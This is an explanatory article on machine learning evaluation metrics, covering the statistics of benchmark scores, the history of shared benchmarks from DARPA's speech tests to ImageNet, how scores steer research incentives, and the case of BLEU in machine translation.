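# Evaluation metrics in machine learning research and how they shape what the field optimises

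## What is an evaluation metric, and what does a score leave out?

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns a machine learning system's outputs on a set of test items into a number. Because these systems learn their behaviour from data rather than explicit instructions, nobody can tell from the code alone how well one works. Developers have to run it on examples and measure the results, such as the share of photographs labelled correctly or programming tasks finished. Researchers use these numbers to compare methods, companies use them to decide whether a new model is ready for release, and government institutes use them to assess what a model could do if misused. Each number depends on someone's decision about what to count, which is rarely visible in the number itself.

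### The parts of a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, consists of 500 tasks from 12 Python repositories (shared collections of code). Each task starts from a real problem report on the code-hosting site GitHub. The system under test is usually an agent, a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. The agent receives the report and has to change the code to fix the problem. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, explains that a solution passes only if it makes the failing software tests pass without breaking the ones that already worked.

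Each task in SWE-bench Verified consists of a report and a condition for success, and the 500 tasks make up the test set. The grader decides whether an output succeeds, and here it is a program that runs the software tests. The metric is the percentage of tasks passed. The harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits used to run a model during the test. Anthropic distinguishes the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks and records results, from the agent harness, which lets a model take actions. A score on SWE-bench Verified therefore measures a model and an agent harness together, even when a press release attributes it to the model.

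A task, a test set and a metric become a benchmark when people share them to compare systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues, includes in its definition that a research community has adopted the benchmark as its common framework. A leaderboard is the public table that ranks systems by their scores, and the best published score is the state of the art. Usage varies, and NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, calls a set of tasks an "evaluation" and notes that others call it a benchmark.

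### The loss and the metric

Training uses a different number, the loss, which measures the system's error. At each step, the training procedure slightly adjusts the system's internal settings in a direction that reduces the loss. For a system that sorts cases into classes, the usual loss on one case is the negative logarithm of the probability the system assigned to the correct class.

Suppose a system outputs the more probable of two possible answers, and training raises the probability it gives the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51. Accuracy on that case jumps from 0 to 1, while the loss falls only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.67. If more training raises the probability to 0.99, the loss drops to 0.01 and accuracy doesn't change. Because accuracy is flat almost everywhere and then jumps, it has no slope for the training procedure to follow. This is the practical reason for training a system to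 minimise the loss even when it will be judged by accuracy.

The metric still influences the final system. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes training data, which the model learns from directly, validation data, which developers use to tune its settings, and test data, which they keep for judging the finished model. Developers commonly compare versions by the metric on the validation data and keep the one that scores best. With language models, the training objective and the metric have also become more similar. The first stage of training minimises error in predicting the next piece of text, but a later stage can train the model on its success at graded tasks, such as passing software tests.

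### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Consider a screening program that examines 1,000 cases, of which 10 are positive (they have the disease, say, or they are fraudulent). Four counts describe everything it can do: true positives (TP), which it flags correctly; false positives (FP), which are false alarms; false negatives (FN), which it misses; and true negatives (TN), which it correctly leaves alone. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, give the standard measures in these terms:

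- Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- Precision, the share of its alarms that are genuine: TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall, the share of the positives that it finds: TP / (TP + FN)
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either is low: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Three imaginary systems come out as follows.

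| System | Positives found | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "no" | 0 of 10 | 0 | 99.0% | undefined | 0% | 0 (by convention) |
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 40 | 95.8% | 16.7% | 80% | 0.28 |
| Cautious | 4 of 10 | 2 | 99.2% | 66.7% | 40% | 0.50 |

The system that always answers "no" is useless, but it has 99% accuracy because 990 of the 1,000 cases are negative. The sensitive system finds most of the positives and ranks first on recall, but last on accuracy. The cautious system has the highest F1, although it misses more than half of the positives.

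Which system is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Count a false alarm as 1 unit of harm and a miss as m units. The total harm is then 10m for the system that always says "no", 2m + 40 for the sensitive one and 6m + 2 for the cautious one. The sensitive system does the least harm when a miss is more than 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems likely if the miss is an untreated tumour and the false alarm is a second scan. The cautious system does the least harm when m is between 0.5 and 9.5, and saying "no" to everything does the least when m is below 0.5. Using accuracy amounts to setting m at 1, even if nobody intended that. NAAIMES gives the example of software that screens job applicants, where one employer may want recall, so as not to overlook strong candidates, and another may want precision, so as to filter out weak ones.

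The sensitive and the cautious system could be the same model with different thresholds. Many classifiers produce a probability, and the developer picks the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold finds more positives but also raises more false alarms. Some metrics avoid this choice by summarising performance over all thresholds. The best known is ROC AUC, which compares recall with the false positive rate, the share of negatives that trigger an alarm. Liu and colleagues warn that it can make a system look better than it is when positives are rare. In the table, for example, 40 false alarms among 990 negatives give a false positive rate of only 4%, even though five out of every six alarms are false.

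### How precise is a score?

A score also depends on which items happened to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of possible questions. The score then estimates how the system would do on the whole pool, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, is

sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

for a proportion p correct on n items. At 80% accuracy this comes to about 1.8 percentage points with 500 items and 7.3 points with 30. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the same 80% means roughly 76 to 84% on the larger test and 66 to 94% on the smaller.

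The difference between two systems' scores carries the uncertainty of both. If both score near 80% on separate sets of 500 items, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, and a gap of less than 5 points could easily be due to chance. Testing both systems on the same items allows an analyst to compare them item by item, which gives a more precise estimate of the difference. Miller recommends doing so wherever possible; with a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the standard error falls back to 1.8 points. Even with this more precise method, many published rankings would not be statistically supported. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analyses one public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant.

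The simple formula for standard error understates uncertainty on small tests. An agent that solves 30 tasks out of 30 gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its score has no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test results with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 30 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from about 89% to 100%.

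Related items cause a larger problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to fail several questions at once. When Miller accounted for this using real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gives. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 school mathematics problems. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. Tasks from one SWE-bench repository are far less alike than variants of one template, but scores still had a spread of 9.0 points on 40 tasks from two repositories, compared with 7.1 on 40 tasks drawn at random.

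All of this assumes that the reader wants to know about the larger pool of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the larger pool of similar questions. Two models can differ reliably on the fixed questions but not on the larger pool. Someone choosing a programming assistant presumably cares about the larger pool, since the bugs in their own code are not among the 500 benchmark questions.

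### Four choices inside every score

Adding test items shrinks the standard error but doesn't change the decisions that went into the metric. Every score depends on four of these decisions, even if they were made by default: what counts as success, whether partial success earns credit, how to combine repeated attempts, and how much weight each task gets.

A solution succeeds on SWE-bench Verified if it passes the software tests, whether or not another programmer could read the code. Anthropic points out that a grader for a flight-booking agent could check the agent's closing message or check whether a reservation exists in the database. Only the second check catches an agent that wrongly reports a booking. Small details of the criterion can also matter a great deal. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce computational results from published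 research. Among other faults, the grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the grading and the tasks, and with a less restrictive agent harness, the model scored 95%. Because these changes were made together, the gain due to grading alone cannot be determined from these figures.

SWE-bench Verified gives no partial credit, so a nearly correct repair scores the same as no repair. Anthropic advises partial credit for tasks with several components, reasoning that a customer-service agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks of four steps each. The first completes five tasks and no steps of the others, while the second completes three steps of every task but finishes none. All-or-nothing grading gives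 the first agent 50% and the second 0%, whereas credit for each step gives them 50% and 75%.

Language models can respond differently each time, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. An agent with an independent 75% chance of solving any task on each attempt has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%. An agent that always solves the same three quarters of the tasks and never solves the others also averages 75% on a single attempt, but it scores 75% on both pass@3 and pass^3. It therefore does worse than the first agent on pass@3 and better on pass^3. Pass@k is the right metric for a programmer who can check several proposals and keep the one that works, while a company whose agent deals with customers unsupervised needs pass^k. The SWE-bench results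 that Qiu analysed record only one attempt per task, so they cannot be used to distinguish these two agents.

Weighting is the choice people notice least. A plain average over tasks gives the most influence to whichever source supplied the most tasks, and on SWE-bench Verified only three of the 12 repositories contribute 40 or more. When Qiu sampled repositories with equal probability instead, average scores were 3 to 4 points lower, though no system's answers had changed. Weighting has a larger effect in the screening example, where it reverses the systems' order on accuracy. Averaging the success rates on positives and negatives, so that each class counts for half, gives the system that always predicts "no" 50% and the sensitive system 88%. Liu and colleagues describe the same choice in problems with many classes, where micro-averaging pools all cases, so common classes dominate, while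 macro-averaging gives each class equal weight.

### Construct and proxy

Most people who look at a score on 500 old problem reports want to learn about something like skill in software engineering, which nobody can observe directly. The ability or property that a score is meant to represent is called its construct, and what the grader checks is a proxy for it. Construct validity is how well the score reflects the construct. It needs separate evidence, which a small standard error does not provide. NAAIMES adds that automatic grading can unintentionally change what an evaluation measures, because evaluators drift towards whatever a machine can score easily. It advises them to check automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample.

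The gap between proxy and construct may be harmless as long as nobody is trying to raise the score. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it. Anthropic encountered a mild form of this problem when it built web search tests for its Claude assistant. If every question in a test calls for a search, the test measures only recall, and developers who tune an agent on it may end up with one that searches for almost everything. The team added questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple, but still needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the test to get the balance right.

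## How did shared scores come to direct machine learning research?

In the late 1970s, few researchers in language and speech measured how well their systems worked. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall a boom when funding was easy to get. At the end of each grant, researchers declared the problems in their last proposal solved and asked for money for something more ambitious. When Kenneth Church, a computational linguist, was preparing a 1988 paper on labelling words by part of speech, colleagues told him that all of syntax was already solved. Shared scores were introduced to curb this habit of declaring problems solved, and at first funders wanted them more than researchers did.

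### The speech recognition tests of 1987 and 1988

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had funded artificial intelligence generously since the 1960s but had little means of checking what it got. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history that draws on interviews and archives, describes programme managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged it by the speakers' body language and nervousness. Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. Apart from one programme in the early 1970s, the area got little money until 1986.

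In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed funding speech recognition by contest, and Charles Wayne organised the first one in 1987. Church credits Wayne with the idea as well. This procedure is now called the common task method. The agency chooses a task, such as transcribing spoken sentences, and gives every team the same recordings and transcripts to build a system with. Each system then transcribes recordings that the agency kept back for the test, and a program compares the result with the correct transcript and returns one number. For speech this is usually the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. A system that gets one word wrong and drops another in a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 20%. Afterwards all the teams have to explain their methods to each other.

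Researchers who studied document search had been using common test collections since the 1960s, and NIST's *shared data and community evaluations* calls one of the early ones "a sensation". DARPA added money and authority, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) considers the reason the method became the norm. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, calls Wayne's idea "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and doubts that any other kind of programme could have found funding in America at the time. The scores also helped to sustain the funding, since a graph of a falling error rate is persuasive. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *fairness and machine learning*, quote Church's observation that researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour.

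Only two teams took part at first. Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system, and the firm BBN entered a hidden Markov model. The model treats speech as a chain of unseen states, roughly the successive parts of each sound. Engineers use transcribed recordings to estimate how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given stretch of sound. The program then looks for the most probable sequence of words given a new recording. Linguists had dismissed this approach as "dumb engineering". According to Koch and Peterson, it won narrowly in 1987 and decisively in 1988, when five more teams joined.

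The narrow win is usually given too much weight. In the first round, in March 1987, BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers, and about a month later Carnegie Mellon reported results on a different 100 sentences from ten speakers. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the data, lists separate tests for that round, one for systems adapted to a known speaker and one for systems meant to work with any speaker. Under those conditions, a small difference could have come from the sentences or the speakers. The 1988 result is better evidence that the statistical approach was ahead.

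Statistical systems owed some of their advantage to the form of the contest. DARPA supplied the transcribed speech they needed most, and systems earned no credit for having a theory of language. Scoring counted a missing "not" and a missing "the" as equal errors. Hourly testing presumably also helped more when a system had thousands of probabilities to adjust than when every change required an expert to rewrite a rule. Still, rule-based systems had the same opportunity to produce correct words and produced fewer of them.

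### Did the first benchmark bring on an AI winter?

Funding for speech research collapsed long before the 1987 test, which was the condition for its return. Koch and Peterson's history gives this sequence, as do Barocas and colleagues and Church, who worked in the field at the time. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links to Koch and Peterson's history but reverses the order. In its account, the test exposed the weakness of AI systems and helped bring on an "AI winter", followed by 25 years of waning interest and scarce funding until the ImageNet contest revived the field in 2012.

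The account is partly true. A wider winter did set in during the late 1980s, with the failure of companies that sold expert systems, which are programs that reason from hand-coded facts and rules. But Koch and Peterson blame the limits of that technology, cheaper personal computers and inflated expectations, and don't mention the speech test as a cause.

The claim of 25 lean years is harder to defend. According to a summary by AAAI, an American association for AI research, a 2020 article by Wayne and the linguist Mark Liberman attributes the successes in speech and language technology partly to DARPA's "strong multiyear funding". DARPA had run most of its speech and language research as common tasks since 1987, according to the abstract of a 2011 talk to the AAAS, the American science association. Other areas adopted common tasks too. Between 2006 and 2009, 5,169 teams competed for a $1 million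 prize from the film company Netflix for predicting its customers' ratings. One family of methods, neural networks, did fall out of favour in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

### What ImageNet changed

A neural network is a system of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. Neural networks returned to prominence through an image-sorting contest. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by some 49,000 online workers. From 2010 to 2017, its creators held a yearly competition to sort images into 1,000 categories, including more than 100 dog breeds. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than 10 percentage points lower than any competitor's.

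AlexNet's design was close to that of a network from 1989, but training on graphics cards allowed it to have 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. ImageNet supplied 1.3 million labelled training images. The result therefore pointed to a method, training a larger network on more data, that any laboratory with enough money could repeat.

Results on a shared benchmark changed the minds of people who had ignored neural networks for years. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, carried a stigma until it produced striking results on a benchmark that the whole community understood. He thinks the change might otherwise have taken many more years. Deep learning gained its own conference, ICLR, in 2013, and publications on neural networks took off at the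 same time. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats that year as the start of the deep learning era.

Control over the tests also shifted from DARPA, which had once chosen the tasks, to companies and elite universities, which now produce most of the benchmarks in wide use. Google and Facebook had the data and computers that this approach required, and they hired leading academics to use them. Koch and Peterson estimate that by 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI research, compared with a little over $6 billion from the US government.

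### Who acts on a score today

Funding is the oldest way that shared scores have directed research. Programme managers look at scores when a grant begins or comes up for renewal, and grant holders write with them in mind. In its final report to DARPA, for example, BBN claims the highest accuracy so far on the "standard government test". Private investors now see scores too. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that chief executives quote their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. He also describes one challenger's results on reasoning benchmarks as a sensation that shook stock markets, although a fall in share prices rarely has a single cause.

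In peer review, two or three reviewers act on scores they read in a table of results some months after the work is finished. Church and Hestness believe that reviewers in computational linguistics now grade papers "more on numbers (and English) than insight". Koch and Peterson go further and call a state-of-the-art result a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the major machine learning conferences. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging papers by their ideas, makes a similar complaint. These are the judgements of participants and of people the historians interviewed, not measured acceptance rates. If they are right, scores have their strongest effect long before review, when researchers choose projects and drop those unlikely to produce the best score.

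Developers act on scores much more often than reviewers do, because they use scores to choose between versions of a model. Hardt writes that during the ImageNet years, developers commonly tried new designs on CIFAR-10, a small set of tiny images in ten classes, and scaled up only the promising ones. A design that did badly on CIFAR-10 might never be tested on a larger dataset, and no published paper would record that it had been dropped.

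When scores are used in marketing and purchasing, some of the people relying on them cannot run the tests themselves. Buyers of computer hardware faced this problem in the 1980s, when each vendor published whichever figures suited it. In 1988 a group that included the engineer John Mashey founded SPEC, which had vendors run the same collection of programs and report how much faster their machines were than a reference machine. The headline number is the geometric mean of these speed-ups, so a machine that runs one program four times as fast as the reference machine and another no faster gets √(4 × 1) = 2. A buyer can use the number to decide which machines to examine and then look up the results for individual programs. Church and Hestness point out that vendors have more reason to raise the number than buyers have to question it, and are usually more skilled.

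Reinforcement learning uses scores to change a system without a person deciding on each change. In one common form, a language model makes several attempts at a programming task, and an automatic grader gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the steps of the successful attempt more likely, in proportion to its 0.75 advantage over the average, and the steps of the others less likely, in proportion to their 0.25 shortfall. This is repeated over many tasks. The grader's criterion therefore changes the system directly, whereas a leaderboard changes it only through researchers, who might decide against a change.

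### Why effort moves to what is scored

Economists study such situations with the principal–agent framework, in which a principal delegates work to an agent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) lists hidden action, where the principal can't see whether the agent's actions faithfully serve her interests, as one source of trouble. A reviewer or a customer likewise can't see how a laboratory spent its year. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when the agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them.

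Suppose a laboratory puts s units of effort into accuracy on a benchmark and u units into reliability under unusual conditions, which nobody scores. It has its own reasons to care about both, worth 6 per unit, and the outside world adds a reward of r for each unit of scored effort. The two kinds of work compete for the same staff and computers, so more of one makes the other more expensive. One further unit of scored effort costs s + u/2, and one further unit of unscored effort costs u + s/2. The laboratory adds each kind until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

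s + u/2 = 6 + r  and  u + s/2 = 6

The solution is s = 4 + 4r/3 and u = 4 − 2r/3, for rewards up to 6. The last two columns of the table show the value to users if the qualities are useful only together (s × u) and if each is useful by itself (s + u).

| Reward r | Scored effort s | Unscored effort u | Value if users need both | Value if each helps by itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
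| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Anyone who watches only the benchmark sees improvement in every row. A modest reward benefits users because it makes the laboratory work harder overall. But if users need both accuracy and reliability, a reward of 3 leaves them no better off than no reward, and a reward of 6 gives them an accurate but unreliable system. If the two kinds of work did not compete, unscored effort would stay at 6 whatever the reward. The harm therefore depends on whether the tasks draw on the same resources and whether a high score can make up for what it displaces.

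Holmström and Milgrom's full model also includes noisy measurement and a risk-averse agent. They conclude that when an important task cannot be measured, the principal may do best to weaken the reward for the measured one, sometimes even paying a fixed wage. The principal can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

In research, unlike in this model, the reward usually goes to first place. A laboratory two points behind the state of the art may gain nothing from one more point of accuracy but could get a publication from three more. The incentive to raise the score is therefore strongest near the top of the ranking.

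A system trained by reinforcement learning is a more extreme case. LaCroix observes that an artificial agent, unlike a human one, has only the values its makers program into it. In the example, this means replacing the laboratory's own 6 with zero, which leaves no unscored effort. Earlier training may have given the system other good qualities, and developers can add further terms to the reward, but the grader does not protect qualities it doesn't check.

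### Do benchmarks entrench the methods that win them?

Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that as one type of model rises, it changes how researchers evaluate every type, which reinforces its rise. They therefore doubt that a type comes to dominate the discipline simply by being better. As deep learning spread, researchers paid more attention to tests with abundant data and computing power, where deep learning does best. Dotan and Milli also argue that such a choice of test carries social and political values. Even if nobody intends it, the choice favours organisations that own large datasets and many computers, and so affects how concentrated power becomes, how much privacy people keep and how much energy research uses.

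The choice of test can decide which method ranks first. In an invented example, method A reaches 85% accuracy with 1,000 training examples and 88% with a million, while method B reaches 70% and 95%. B ranks first in a table of best accuracies, but a hospital with 1,000 patient records would want A. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, which would have shown that A is better with 1,000 examples and B with a million. Koch and Peterson find that tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these curves. They add that when significance means a state-of-the-art score, the safest project for a researcher's career is a small change to the method that already holds the record.

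The history also contains evidence against entrenchment. In 1988 and again in 2012, shared scores overturned the favoured approach and promoted a method that many experts looked down on. Without a common test, the rule-based researchers could have gone on calling their rivals' work dumb engineering. Both cases are still consistent with Dotan and Milli's argument, because the winning methods gain a great deal from more data and computing power, and the tests supplied the data. But they suggest that benchmarks entrench a way of succeeding more than any particular group of researchers.

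Earlier ways of judging and funding research were hardly neutral either. Church and Hestness remember reviewers in computational linguistics who graded papers from their own school of thought high and the others low. In document search, where shared tests were long established, a paper with good numbers did well whichever school it came from. Funding had also depended on personal ties. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, said of DARPA's early grants that students of a few prominent researchers were "in" and everyone else was out. The AAAS abstract suggests that lower barriers to entry may have been among the common task method's most important effects, along with faster communication between scientists.

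Some of the people who benefited have since become critics. Church helped found a forum for data-driven work in the early 1990s, when he and his colleagues wanted only "a seat at the table". He later complained that the field had little room left for other approaches. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, warn that pursuing state-of-the-art numbers crowds out collaboration with other disciplines and could raise expectations high enough to cause another AI winter. Entry has also become more expensive. TIMIT, a set of speech recordings that Barocas and colleagues count among the oldest benchmark datasets, first came out on a CD-ROM in 1988. By contrast, François Chollet, then a well-known engineer at Google, told Koch and Peterson that the cost of training a leading model had risen from $1 million to $100 million.

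## Do researchers follow the metric, and can a new metric redirect them?

Most complaints about score-chasing come from people inside the field and from historians who interviewed them. Publication records offer a partial check on these complaints. Researchers have counted which metrics papers report, which datasets they use and which qualities their authors say the work has.

### Metrics, datasets and stated values

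Papers with Code was a public website on which volunteers and software recorded the scores in machine learning papers. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) used its records to see which metrics researchers report. The data covered 32,209 results from 3,867 papers on 2,298 benchmark datasets. Contributors had entered the metrics under 812 names, including 63 for F1 alone, and the team sorted these by hand into 187 metrics. The site listed only one metric for 77.2% of the datasets. Accuracy was the most common metric, listed for 38% of the datasets, and it was the only metric for 83.1% of those datasets.

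Alternatives that handle rare classes better were almost absent. The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts of a classifier's results and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for random guessing. In the earlier screening example, the system that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 99% but a coefficient of 0 (by convention), while the sensitive system gets 0.35 and the cautious one 0.51. None of the 2,298 datasets used this coefficient. F1 has a general form that can weight recall and precision unequally, but a version with unequal weights appeared only once. Equal weights are defensible when a benchmark serves no particular application, but a poor guide for anyone with a specific application in mind.

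Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used the same website to study datasets. They took 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and face recognition, and measured how unevenly the papers on each task were spread over the available datasets. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. With x_i as the number of times papers use dataset i, n as the number of datasets and x̄ as the average use, it is

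G = Σ|x_i − x_j| / (2n²x̄)

where the sum runs over all pairs of datasets, and a correction for small samples multiplies the result by n/(n − 1). A task whose papers use all datasets equally gets 0, and one whose papers all use the same dataset gets 1. Suppose a task has five datasets, which papers use 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times. Its corrected coefficient is 0.60, which was the median for real tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was weaker in language processing, where even its direction depended on the statistical model.

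A shortage of new datasets can't explain this. In the median task, 62.5% of the distinct datasets were made for that task, yet 57.8% of the recorded use went to datasets borrowed from other tasks. Only 7.49% of image generation papers tested their systems on data built for image generation. Across all tasks, twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of all uses. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that some concentration is healthy, because researchers can compare methods only if they share a test, and few institutions can afford to collect medical records or driving logs.

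These counts show what researchers used but not what they said they were trying to achieve. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. It covered more than 3,500 sentences and recorded every quality the papers presented as desirable. Performance, usually meaning a better score than earlier systems, appeared in 96% of the papers, and generalisation in 89%. 68% of the papers mentioned no societal need for the work, 4% argued rigorously for a link to one, and 98% mentioned no possible harm.

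The percentages count papers that mention a value, however briefly, so a paper that praises its accuracy once counts as much as one that discusses little else. Two annotators read 40% of the papers and agreed only moderately on which values each contained, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed better on societal need (0.60) and possible harm (0.79), so the finding that papers rarely mention these subjects is more reliable. In the textual analysis, authors consistently treated performance as correctness averaged over individual cases with equal weight, which matches the dominance of accuracy that Blagec and colleagues found. Efficiency appeared in 84% of the papers, but authors valued needing few resources in only 15% of those. They more often presented efficiency as a way to run larger models or use more data.

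### What happened to Papers with Code

Papers with Code, which supplied the data for two of these studies, disappeared in mid-2025. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that some of its data is permanently lost, including historical tables of results and links between papers and independent versions of their code. It attributes the site's disappearance to the host organisation's priorities, which no longer favoured maintaining it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it would continue the work, but it required models to be publicly available on its own platform, whereas Papers with Code had accepted results from any platform.

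Hugging Face filled part of the gap on 28 July 2025 with a list of trending papers, ordered by how many users had recently starred their code on GitHub, according to its *Changelog* (2025). This ranking rewards attention, which a paper can attract without a high score on any benchmark. Benchmark tables returned in May 2026, when a member of Hugging Face's open-source team started a new site under the old name. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, counts about 3,000 evaluations after its first week, roughly a tenth of what the old site held in 2020. Its tables can show several metrics at once, such as word error rate and processing speed for speech recognition. Users can also copy a leaderboard as an image to post on social media.

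### Machine translation and BLEU

Machine translation is the best-documented case of researchers staying with one metric. Human judgement of translations is slow and expensive, so in 2001 researchers at IBM proposed BLEU, which compares a system's output with a human reference translation. BLEU calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, and the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, lowered if the output is shorter than the reference.

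Suppose the reference is "the museum is not open on Mondays in winter", and two systems translate the same original sentence.

| Sequences found in the reference | "the museum is open on Mondays in winter" | "in winter the museum is closed on Mondays" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single words | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Two words | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Three words | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Four words | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
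| BLEU | 61 | 0 |

The geometric mean for the first translation is (1 × 6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5)^(1/4), or 0.69. The translation has eight words and the reference has nine, so BLEU multiplies this by e^(1 − 9/8), or 0.88, which gives 0.61 (researchers usually write 61). The second translation gets zero because one of its four shares is zero, even though it is correct and the first reverses the meaning. BLEU is less harsh in normal use because researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, where a single zero matters less. Blagec and colleagues note that the original formula was never meant for single sentences.

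Researchers have proposed many alternatives to BLEU. METEOR (2005) also measures how much of the reference the output covers, and it counts synonyms and related word forms as matches. Several comparisons found that it agreed with human judges better than BLEU. BERTScore (2019) uses a language model to compare words by their meaning in context. But a newer metric can have the same fault as BLEU. Translation error rate (2006), which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, also gives a better score to the wrong sentence about the museum, because that sentence needs one edit and the correct one needs three.

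Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined how far such alternatives had spread. They read 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020, each comparing the quality of at least two translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them. 74.3% relied on BLEU alone, with no second metric or human evaluation, and this share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the same period, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics and reported that they agreed with human judges better than BLEU did. 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at those conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them.

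The choice of metric could affect which system came first. In a 2020 contest for translation from Japanese to English, a system called NiuTrans scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than one from Tohoku University and its partners, a gap that most papers would have taken as a clear improvement. Human judges ranked the Tohoku system first. It also came first on chrF, a metric based on sequences of characters, but only by 0.536 to 0.535, and Marie and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant. For this pair of systems, the chrF result is better evidence that the BLEU ranking was fragile than that the Tohoku system was superior.

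Marie and colleagues suggest that researchers kept BLEU so that they could compare their scores with those in earlier papers. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from previous work instead of running the older systems again. Someone who has only a published BLEU score can't calculate chrF for the same system, so a paper that relies on copied BLEU scores has to use BLEU for the comparison. But these comparisons are unreliable. Common ways of preparing the text raised the Tohoku system's BLEU score from 25.5 to 27.8 without changing its translations. That 2.3-point increase is more than twice the gap between the top two systems.

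Comparability explains why papers kept reporting BLEU better than it explains why they reported no other metric. Most papers didn't copy scores from earlier work, and computing a second automatic metric takes almost no extra work once the translations exist. Reviewers may be part of the reason. One reviewer in 2017 was "rather suspicious" of authors who reported METEOR without BLEU. Authors also take a risk by adding a second metric, since it might contradict a result they could have published with BLEU alone. The review ends in 2020, too early to show whether metrics based on language models, such as BERTScore, later displaced BLEU.

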